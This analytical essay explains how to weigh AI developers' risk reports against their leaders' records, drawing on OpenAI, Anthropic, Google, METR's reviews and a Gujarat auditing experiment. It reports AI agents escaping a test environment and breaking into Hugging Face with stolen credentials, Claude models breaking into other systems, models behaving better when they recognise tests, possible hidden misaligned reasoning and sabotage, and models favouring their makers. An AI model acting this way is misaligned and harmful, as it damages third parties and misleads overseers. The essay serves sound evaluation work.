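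The incidents that outsiders could in principle check deserve the most weight. During many hours of briefings, Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had released the system in India without completing the required review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said under his own name that the breach was "completely ignored". Amodei also objected to a clause in a contract with Microsoft, and Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. Outsiders could check the contract for the clause, but they would need a witness to confirm that Altman denied it was there.

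The Decoder reports that Altman replied to the investigation in a blog post, where he admitted to mishandling the conflict with the old board and to being "conflict-averse, which has caused great pain for me and OpenAI". Conflict aversion could well explain why someone tells people what they want to hear. It would make Altman less blameworthy than a deliberate liar, but it would not make his reassurances more reliable.

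A person with a poor record on one kind of statement can still be right about other things. Mowshowitz thinks Altman lies often, yet he judged Altman's account of the falling-out between Altman and Elon Musk more accurate than Musk's.

### A broken promise and a repeatable test

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained to Murati, who reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The company dissolved the team in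 May 2024, as The Next Web recounts.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing, because the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power had since grown tenfold, a team that received everything it was promised would have had 2 percent of the new total. But the team lasted less than a year, and growth does not explain why Murati would call the commitment unrealistic. OpenAI probably broke the promise, but perhaps by less than the figures suggest. An OpenAI researcher has also pointed out that alignment work continues there and is among the company's largest research programmes.

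Suppose OpenAI makes three statements about a new model. It promises to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. It reports that staff searched the model's internal logs and found no serious incidents. It says the model scored 62 percent on a public test.

The broken pledge matters a great deal in judging whether OpenAI would keep a promise of access. It might lower a reader's confidence from 80 percent to about 50 percent. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say that Altman publicly made such a promise on September 12. Access takes less computing power than the old pledge required, but it creates other inconveniences, and leaders may again find that a popular commitment gets in the way.

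The pledge matters much less to the search of the logs. People can fail to deliver resources and still report honestly on what they found, so a small adjustment is enough. The pledge doesn't matter to the test score once an independent laboratory has run the test and also got 62 percent. The score might still be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but that weakness comes from the test and would be the same for any developer.

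Lobbying is a kind of politics, but it can also belong under promises. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman said the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies, but OpenAI has lobbied against a California safety bill and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI will support regulation when it comes to a vote, but not a reason to doubt a test result. The columnist disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, which might affect the column's tone, but readers can check independently which bills OpenAI opposed.

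Reorganisations are harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team across other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that leaders for each area of risk all reported to its head of safety. Both sides describe much the same arrangement and disagree about what to call it. The change is evidence about honesty, omissions or promises only if it led to fewer or weaker tests.

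### The three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, when it said a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

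OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

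The three gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak did his best to follow them. Korbak added separately that the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

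These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both sides agree that the dispute was about handling information, but they disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether the three researchers broke them, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. The wording of the policies in force at the time and Korbak's messages to METR would help settle these questions. Wang's account may be the easiest to check, because requests to an IT department are normally dated. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel records private, so its failure to publish them is weak evidence against it. The researchers also have careers to protect, which could affect their accounts.

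The dismissals mainly affect what OpenAI might leave out of its safety evidence. If staff no longer know what they are allowed to tell an outside evaluator, they might share less, even if the company was right to dismiss these three. According to the letter, former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but the people who wrote it are not neutral witnesses. For now, it is reasonable to be slightly less confident that OpenAI's evidence is complete. That adjustment should grow if METR or another evaluator reports losing access, and disappear if access continues as before.

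The letter also counts in OpenAI's favour in one respect. The people who wrote it had just lost their jobs and had reason to criticise the company, yet they called the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors "among our proudest achievements". They also said that until the dismissals they had been free to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Favourable statements from people in that position make it more likely that METR got an honest account of the incident.

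OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the break-in, but less than if nobody else could have discovered it. The victim was another company, which might have noticed the intrusion and announced it. Inviting METR to investigate was a stronger sign of candour, since OpenAI could not be sure what METR would publish.

### Anthropic and the charge of untrustworthiness

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, published a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He compared what the company and its leaders said with what the company later did. He asked current and prospective employees to consider which conclusion the evidence supported.

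One reader agreed that Anthropic had done some questionable things and that it was useful to have them in one place, but objected to the verdict that Anthropic was untrustworthy. The reader wanted to know whether that meant compared with other AI developers, companies in general, or people in general. It was also hard to tell what Samin had documented from what he had inferred. For example, the post treated Anthropic as no less focused on commercial success than OpenAI. Both sell products, but a proper comparison would require something like the share of staff, computing power and executives' time that each devotes to those products. The reader would have preferred a few well-supported charges, measured against a stated standard, before any conclusions about character.

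Samin answered that a blunt verdict can accurately describe a complicated organisation. He asked critics to point to unfair passages and offered to correct them. That was reasonable, since a reader who objects to a whole post should be able to name a passage. But the verdict doesn't much help someone judging a risk report, who can't work out from "untrustworthy" whether to doubt the test scores, the omissions or the promises. Another participant suggested the more useful question of whether we should expect this company to keep its commitments when it has an incentive to break them. We can look for an answer in the company's record without guessing at anyone's motives.

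Some of the discussion was about Samin himself. The reader who had objected to the verdict cited earlier posts of his that seemed careless, and speculated that Samin assumed bad faith because he was Russian. Careless earlier work is a good reason to check the links in a new post, but the author's nationality is not a reason to doubt it. The reader disclosed that about two-thirds of his own wealth was in OpenAI shares, which would, if anything, give him a financial reason to favour attacks on Anthropic. None of this matters to someone who has followed a link and seen that Anthropic said one thing and did another.

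Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the clearest test of whether the company keeps its promises. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic argued that the world would not be safer if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on.

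The change is very well documented, since Anthropic published both versions, but its meaning is less clear. Leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and the argument about rivals is serious, but it was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. For predicting what the company will do, it makes little difference whether its leaders were insincere then or changed their minds later. In either case, they gave up a demanding commitment as it became more likely to matter, which justifies giving similar promises moderately less weight.

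The motive matters more for judging honesty. A company that announces a change and gives its reasons has not deceived anyone about its current policy. OpenAI's superalignment pledge seems to have lapsed without an announcement, which is worse in this respect because outsiders went on believing that the team had resources it lacked. Still, a reader who trusts OpenAI's future promises less because it did not keep its computing pledge should also trust Anthropic's less because it changed its commitment to pause.

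Anthropic's publication of findings against itself is evidence about omissions and counts in its favour. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the gap in its biological weapons filters, so disclosing it justifies a moderate adjustment. Disclosing the four break-ins by Claude models deserves less credit, as does OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, because the owners of the affected systems might have noticed. Neither of Anthropic's disclosures makes its promises more reliable or shows that its searches were thorough, and the late discovery of the fourth break-in suggests that one search was not.

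### Google and the value of a quiet reputation

Google's leaders attract much less of this kind of criticism. No board has accused its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, of a lack of candour, and no former colleague has circulated seventy pages of his messages. This is not a reason to check Google's safety evidence less.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reason not to rely on Google's leaders to publish safety results promptly. Google made the model available to the public on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limitations, until April 16. The first card was short, and outside experts complained that it said too little about dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Google and other developers had promised the US government that they would publish reports on significant new public models. Google said that the release was experimental and that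 documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model and could not read the results of its safety tests.

A three-week delay is a minor failure, and it doesn't suggest that anyone falsified a result. It justifies slightly less trust in Google's promises to publish on time. Readers could find the delay by comparing two dates, and nothing in the reputation of Google's leaders would have led them to expect it.

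A reader can weigh silence about a leader as they would a missing test result. Suppose insiders publicly accuse a dishonest chief executive 20 percent of the time and an honest one 10 percent of the time. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of dishonesty, and lowers a reader's confidence that the executive is honest from 80 percent to 67 percent. Silence has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, in favour of honesty, and raises that confidence from 80 percent to 82 percent.

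How much we learn about a leader also depends on luck. Much of what we know about Altman came out because a board tried to remove him and then had to explain itself. Google's executives may be more candid than he is, or they may not have fallen out with a director who had documented their conduct.

### Facts and adjustments

The table applies the scale to each company. The adjustments are for statements that readers can't check themselves, and they should not be added across different types of claim.

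| Fact | Type of claim affected | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board's 2023 statement, without examples | Altman's own assurances | Small, downward |
| Reported false statements about safety approvals | Altman's word that a review took place | Moderate to large, downward |
| India release not mentioned to the board | Omissions | Moderate, downward |
| OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power | Promises | Moderate to large, downward |
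| Dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers | Omissions, especially what staff tell outside evaluators | Small, downward, until more evidence appears |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and invitation to METR | Omissions | Small to moderate, upward |
| Samin's overall verdict on Anthropic | None, apart from the incidents he documents | None |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause | Promises | Moderate, downward |
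| Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its filters | Omissions | Moderate, upward |
| Google's late model card | Promises to publish on time | Small, downward |
| Absence of scandal about Google's leaders | Reported data and omissions | Close to none |
| A leader's wealth, charm or party politics | None | None |
| Any fact in this table | A test result that outsiders have reproduced | None |

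## Reading a risk report on its evidence

Facts about a company's leaders can affect the wrong parts of a judgment even after a reader has sorted them carefully. Working in a fixed order helps to prevent this, because the reader reaches a verdict on the evidence before thinking about who presented it:

1. Before reading the report, write down what would count as adequate evidence.
2. Split the report into separate claims.
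3. For each claim, record the evidence the developer has shown, the evidence it has withheld, and the inference that connects the evidence to the claim.
4. Judge whether the conclusion is true and, separately, whether the report supports it.
5. Consider leadership reputation last, and only for the evidence that the developer has withheld.

### Deciding what would be enough

Once readers know the result of a test, they can easily find reasons to accept or reject the test. A standard written beforehand makes this harder, provided that any developer's report could meet it or fail it. For the claim that a model cannot yet replace human researchers, a reader might ask for the opinions of people who have worked with the model for several weeks, given on a scale that distinguishes a 1 percent chance from a 40 percent chance. The reader might also ask for a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend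 on anyone's opinion.

It helps to translate the developer's descriptions of risk into numbers. Two people who agree with everything in a report can still disagree about the report if one takes "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean 1 in 20.

Claims of danger need to meet a standard of evidence too. Someone who wants a controlled experiment before believing a reassurance should not treat one alarming transcript as proof of danger. The stakes may justify taking precautions on weak evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger.

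A written standard is also useful when a developer changes its own standard. Between its February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold may be better, but if a rating stays the same while the threshold changes, readers can't assume the model would have received that rating under the old threshold.

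### Splitting the report into claims

Anthropic numbered its claims in the misalignment section of the August report, so readers can see how they fit together. Four smaller claims support the third one, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its alignment tests. It considers such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" given either its experience with adversarial training or how it trained these particular models.

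None of the four lines of evidence is as strong as the claim they support, but together they could still justify it if they can fail independently. Suppose a reader starts at even odds of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence cuts those odds to a third. Four independent lines would reduce the probability to about 1 percent. If all four depend on one assumption, such as that Anthropic's tests would have exposed a misaligned model, they may be worth little more than a single line, which would leave the probability near 25 percent. The note on inference should therefore cover whether the lines of evidence share a weakness.

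Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the claims AI companies make about losing control of their systems are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. A reader can try rewriting a vague claim as one that could turn out to be false. For example, "our monitoring is effective" might become "our monitoring would catch at least nine in ten attempts to disable it". If nothing in the report bears on the rewritten claim, the reader should record that the developer has shown no evidence for it.

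Cotra also thought that no company's public claims covered all the important questions. A reader who goes through a report claim by claim can miss these gaps by focusing on what the developer chose to discuss. Adding a line for each claim that the conclusion needs but the developer never made can help catch them.

The list remains useful after the reader has reached a verdict. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that Anthropic retroactively judged the risks from known chemical and biological weapons to be worse after it discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters. A reader who had listed the earlier claims could have found the ones that relied on those filters and revised only those.

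### METR's review of the automated research section

Anthropic's February 2026 report included a section on automated research and development. An AI system that could do research by itself might greatly speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

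METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* illustrates the middle steps. Anthropic had not numbered its claims, so METR picked out five that it considered the main supports of the argument. It assessed the reasoning behind each claim, the information Anthropic had given, and whether the claim was true. METR called an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion, and "critical" if it would have led METR to disagree with that conclusion.

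| Claim | Reasoning | Information | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This would still be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
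| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it will need to write fuller reports | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR doubted the second claim, which is easy to overlook because it only links the first and the third. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This could speed up AI progress enormously without being full automation. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, perhaps one comparing AI systems with human experts in several sciences.

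For the first claim, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had saturated most of its tests. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 2 percent and one who put it at 40 percent would both have chosen it, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two possibilities. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any percentage.

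METR also doubted that employees could estimate such chances well. In its own experiments on programmers' productivity, it had found that people were poor judges of how AI affected their work.

It considered the small sample a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all had given the reassuring answer, up to about 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But the larger problem would have remained even in a survey of 1,000 people with the same answer options.

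The survey's wording was another minor issue. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher category of risk. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought both might have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That may be true, but Anthropic did not recheck the other 11. If one person in five misread the question, about two of those 11 reassuring answers were also mistakes.

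Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

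METR wrote two versions of its review. The first assessed the report as it stood on April 27, and the second assumed Anthropic would make some corrections, including one addressing the missing answer. In the second version, which the table follows, METR no longer had a significant issue with the information Anthropic had provided, but it still found the evidence inadequate because the survey itself was weak.

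### Agreeing without adequate support

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. Its agreement depended substantially on evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, including estimating how long a software task could take a person before the model was likely to fail at it. The public had also been using the model for months, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated any field of science that mattered for the risk.

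In correspondence, Anthropic had also given METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how its staff used the model. METR found these helpful but not sufficient.

A lack of public reports that a model has a capability can be strong evidence that it doesn't, depending on how likely people were to notice. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent chance that a model can automate a scientific field. If it could, there might be a 90 percent chance that somebody would have credibly shown this after several months of public use. The lack of reports then lowers the estimate to about 0.5 percent. After only a week, the chance of someone showing it might be 20 percent, and the lack of reports would lower the estimate only to about 4 percent.

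This kind of evidence builds up only after a model is released, so a developer can't use it to justify the release and never has it for a model kept for internal use. METR therefore limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and said explicitly that the agreement did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

If a journalist had merged the two verdicts, the headline could have said either that METR backed Anthropic or that it rejected Anthropic's report. The first might have led readers to think that Anthropic's methods were good enough for its next model, and the second that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

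Even METR's grades did not entirely separate how well the report supported its conclusion from whether the conclusion was right. METR defined an issue as critical by how much it affected the conclusion, and acknowledged that it might have called some of the problems critical if it had not had outside evidence. Readers should grade the support as if the report were all they had. Otherwise, the same weak survey could get a better grade because other people had tested the model.

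### Bringing in the leaders

The reader should consider leadership reputation only at this point. It matters little in the February example. Whatever readers think of Anthropic's leaders, they can see that an answer of "less than 50 percent" cannot establish that a risk is very low. METR's tests and the public's experience with the model did not depend on those leaders either.

Reputation does matter for the follow-up conversations, because METR received only summaries of them, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees. The missing answer is a reason to trust the company's summaries of its staff's views slightly less. But Anthropic passed the employee's reply on to METR, which is a small point in favour of its openness with reviewers. Readers who trust the summaries completely should still reach nearly the same conclusion about the risk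 as readers who hardly trust them, because even a perfectly reported survey would have provided little evidence about whether the risk was 2 percent or 40 percent.

The withheld evidence matters more in the August report. By then, readers had also seen much argument about Anthropic's character. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done, including starting a team to design its own chips, making enormous deals for computing power, and writing to Congress about the incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, such as its strong biological safeguards.

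Most of this has no bearing on the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Neither a chip team nor support for a state law affects the accuracy of a summary of monitoring records. The letter to Congress is more relevant, because in it Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and it later retreated from that interpretation. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A reader could reasonably put somewhat less trust in Anthropic's interpretation of incidents whose transcripts remain private, while trusting its count of them as much as before.

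Readers sometimes have better information than a developer's reputation about what it has withheld. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the misalignment section for METR, read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who learns this should lower their estimate of the monitoring on that basis, but not lower it again out of a general suspicion that companies hide bad news.

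### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk five times between October 2025 and November 2026. The first two reviews dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Review | Subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low | Clear and reasonably complete, but perhaps overconfident in places |
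| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Generally clear, but several smaller claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the August report | Best guess was that the risk was low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
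| November 2026 | Automated research in the August report | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold | Much of the important private evidence had several plausible interpretations |

METR agreed with the overall rating in all five reviews, but its opinion of the support for those ratings became much less favourable. The reviews are not directly comparable, because they covered different dangers and models, and METR's access varied. Still, anyone who recorded only whether METR agreed would have missed the change.

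METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the most favourable. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this claim did not specify precisely which tasks it covered, and that the model might still be able to do simple reasoning about misaligned goals without revealing it. METR also thought that Opus 4 could in theory be acting on something like misaligned instincts that the tests had missed, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

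By March 2026, METR was more worried about the tests themselves. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, and METR suspected there was more to find. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues again agreed with the rating, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Mowshowitz summarized both conclusions in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

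METR's agreements in October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 were based partly on limited capability, so they are not independent endorsements of Anthropic's safety work. This reason will weaken if the company's next model is much more capable, even if the same leaders publish an equally careful report.

In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true, since a warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger. METR's view was more alarming than Anthropic's, and it deserves the same questions about evidence. The public can answer few of them because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence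 that METR had found most informative.

### Hiding the developer's name

Reading in the right order takes some self-discipline. The students who denied that their liking for an instructor had affected their ratings show how little people notice such influences. Masked assessment doesn't rely on judges to notice their own bias, because someone hides the developer's identity from them.

To hide which company wrote a report, an editor has to remove the company's name and the names of its products, staff, partners and internal policies. House style is harder to remove. Anthropic has its own vocabulary for levels of safeguards and its own habit of grading claims from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", so anyone who has read one of its reports would recognise the next. The editor can rewrite the text in neutral language, but a second person should then check that the meaning hasn't changed.

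A famous model is difficult to disguise even after these steps. Its test scores are public, and a specialist may recognise the combination. Anyone who follows the news may also recognise the model if the report mentions a break-in at Hugging Face or eleven months without biological weapons filters. Removing those details would protect the developer's identity, but it would also remove the evidence.

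Masking parts of a report is more practical. In a masked account of the February survey, a developer asked 16 employees whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 percent. Five people initially gave higher answers, and the developer contacted only those five. It then concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. A statistician could assess that reasoning without knowing who the developer was or which model it had built.

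Reviewers can assess test designs, sample sizes, questionnaires, statistical calculations and the logic from premises to conclusion without knowing which developer wrote the report. Arguments that rely on the developer's history are harder to assess this way. For example, Anthropic's claim about its experience with earlier models means little without a description of that experience, and the description might identify the company.

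Whoever prepares the material could favour one side by choosing the weakest passages, so the choice should follow a rule, such as including every statistical argument in the section. Afterwards, the judges should guess which developer wrote the material. If there were seven equally likely candidates and about one guess in seven was right, the disguise probably worked. If most guesses were right, the assessment wasn't masked, and nobody should describe it as masked.

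The judges can then learn the company's name and revise their verdicts, giving a reason for each change. If the company has withheld failed tests before, that is a reason to think again about missing results, but not to find a new fault in a calculation that had seemed correct.

### Judging the method before the result

Results-blind review hides the outcome instead of the name. Some scientific journals do this with registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the proposed method before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. The reviewers can't reject a method because they dislike the result, and the researchers have less reason to search for a pleasing one.

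For a risk report, this means outsiders would see a test plan before the developer ran the test. A reviewer who saw Anthropic's questionnaire in advance could have pointed out that the lowest answer was too broad, and adding another option would have taken almost no effort. The company could also have stated in the plan which employees it would contact afterwards. Once the answers were in, any criticism of the survey was also a criticism of a reassuring result, and changing the scale would have meant surveying everyone again.

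Results-blind review is often more practical than masking for a well-known model. Without seeing the results, a reviewer who knows the test is Anthropic's and dislikes the company's leaders still can't tell whether calling the test weak will hurt the company or help it. If the model later fails, the reviewer will already have said how much that failure should count.

But a good plan can still be carried out badly. A reviewer who saw only the plan could not have found the miscounted answer, so someone also has to check the finished study. A developer could also run the test privately and submit the plan only after seeing the result. When companies release models every few months, outside reviewers may not have time to approve each test.

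Readers of a published report can roughly check whether its test scores could change their opinion. They usually know the overall rating but often not the individual scores. A colleague can cover those scores, and the reader can then write down what a high score and a low score would each imply. If neither would change the reader's opinion, either the test is uninformative or the reader has already decided.

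### AI models as readers

Language models can read a 186-page report in minutes, and many people will ask them for a verdict on it. The fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues does not show how a model treats the company that made it.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested this with 21 models from seven companies. They gathered 206 negative news stories about those companies, mainly from *The New York Times* and links on the technology site Hacker News. They used 25 prompts to ask the models about the stories, for example whether an article was correct or how it reflected on a chief executive. Other models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper registered their main hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers.

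The researchers adjusted for how positive each model was in general, how damaging each story was, and differences between prompts and between graders. The resulting score measured how much more favourable a company's models were when the story was about their own maker. A score of 1 would mean they were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, and 0 would mean no partiality.

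The score was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. None of these four results could plausibly be due to chance. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero. On the five-point grading scale, xAI's score corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Someone reading a single answer from an OpenAI model would be very unlikely to notice a difference that small, but it could matter across millions of answers.

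Finke and Casper could not tell why this happened. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or the models might develop the tendency without anyone intending it, for instance from training on employees' favourable writing about their employer. At the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. That may be a real improvement, but newer models may also be better at recognising tests. At least 23 answers from Claude models included suspicions of this general kind, such as that the user might be checking whether the model would believe an invented document about Anthropic.

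The graders in the same experiment did not favour their makers. The researchers had not told them which model had written each answer, so they would have had to guess whom to favour. This is encouraging for masked assessment by AI models, though it doesn't show how the graders would have behaved if they had known the names. News stories also differ from risk reports, where a model has to assess tests and arguments, so the scores may not carry over.

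The August report has a section of about two pages in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. Including it was reasonable, since a model may notice a gap that its makers missed, and readers can check any specific objection for themselves. But Claude's approval is very weak evidence, because a misaligned model that wanted to avoid detection would probably approve of a sound assessment, just as a well-aligned one would. Readers would also need to know how Anthropic had instructed Claude, and whether Anthropic would have published a hostile review.

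Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or none at all, for politically sensitive work. For a risk report, it would be sensible to remove the developer's name first and give the models narrow tasks, such as listing every claim or finding claims stated more confidently in the summary than in the body. Each model should quote the passages it relies on so a person can look them up. Asking a model whether the developer is trustworthy risks the partiality that Finke and Casper measured, and it skips the first four steps.

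## Using outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can sometimes see evidence that a developer withholds from everyone else. When METR reads the private version of a risk report and vouches for it, readers have to trust METR, rather than Anthropic's leaders, about the private passages. This helps only if the evaluator would notice the developer's mistakes, and it won't if the same things mislead them both.

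In the earlier example, a reader who is 40 percent sure that a developer is careful hears that its model passed a test and puts the probability of safety at 0.59. Suppose the reader is 80 percent sure that an outside evaluator is careful, and the evaluator also reports a pass on a separate test of the same quality. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the developer's, its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 ÷ 0.36, or 2.67. Multiplying that by the developer's ratio of 1.44 gives 3.84, which raises the probability of safety to 0.79.

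Suppose the evaluator only reads a log that the developer supplies and runs no test. A careless developer would supply a convincing log of a pass, and the evaluator would confirm it in good faith. The probability stays at 0.59 no matter how honest and skilled the evaluator is.

An outside evaluator can make the same errors as a developer because of financial ties, friendships or shared methods. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, similar tests will falsely reassure both the developer and an evaluator with no ties to it. Shared errors can also exaggerate danger, for instance if the staff of both organisations already believe that AI is advancing very fast.

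### What to ask about an evaluator

Five questions cover most of the ways in which an evaluator's errors can come to match a developer's:

- Who chose the evaluator, and who pays it?
- What could it see, and did it test anything itself?
- Could the developer stop publication or remove passages?
- What ties do its staff and funders have to the developer, its rivals or its critics?
- Does anyone check its work?

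The same questions apply when a developer's critics hire the evaluator. A campaign group that chooses and pays an evaluator, and can withhold an uninteresting result, has as much influence over the published findings as a company would.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on these questions took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

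The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to change those terms (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules, while the other half went on hiring their own auditors.

The new rules made several changes at once. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool whatever the readings were. Technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audits and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were close to these repeat measurements.

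Technicians also re-measured plants under the old rules, so the researchers could see how honest auditors were under that system. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules wrongly showed a plant complying with the standard. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent of readings.

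The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face action from a regulator that now had accurate figures.

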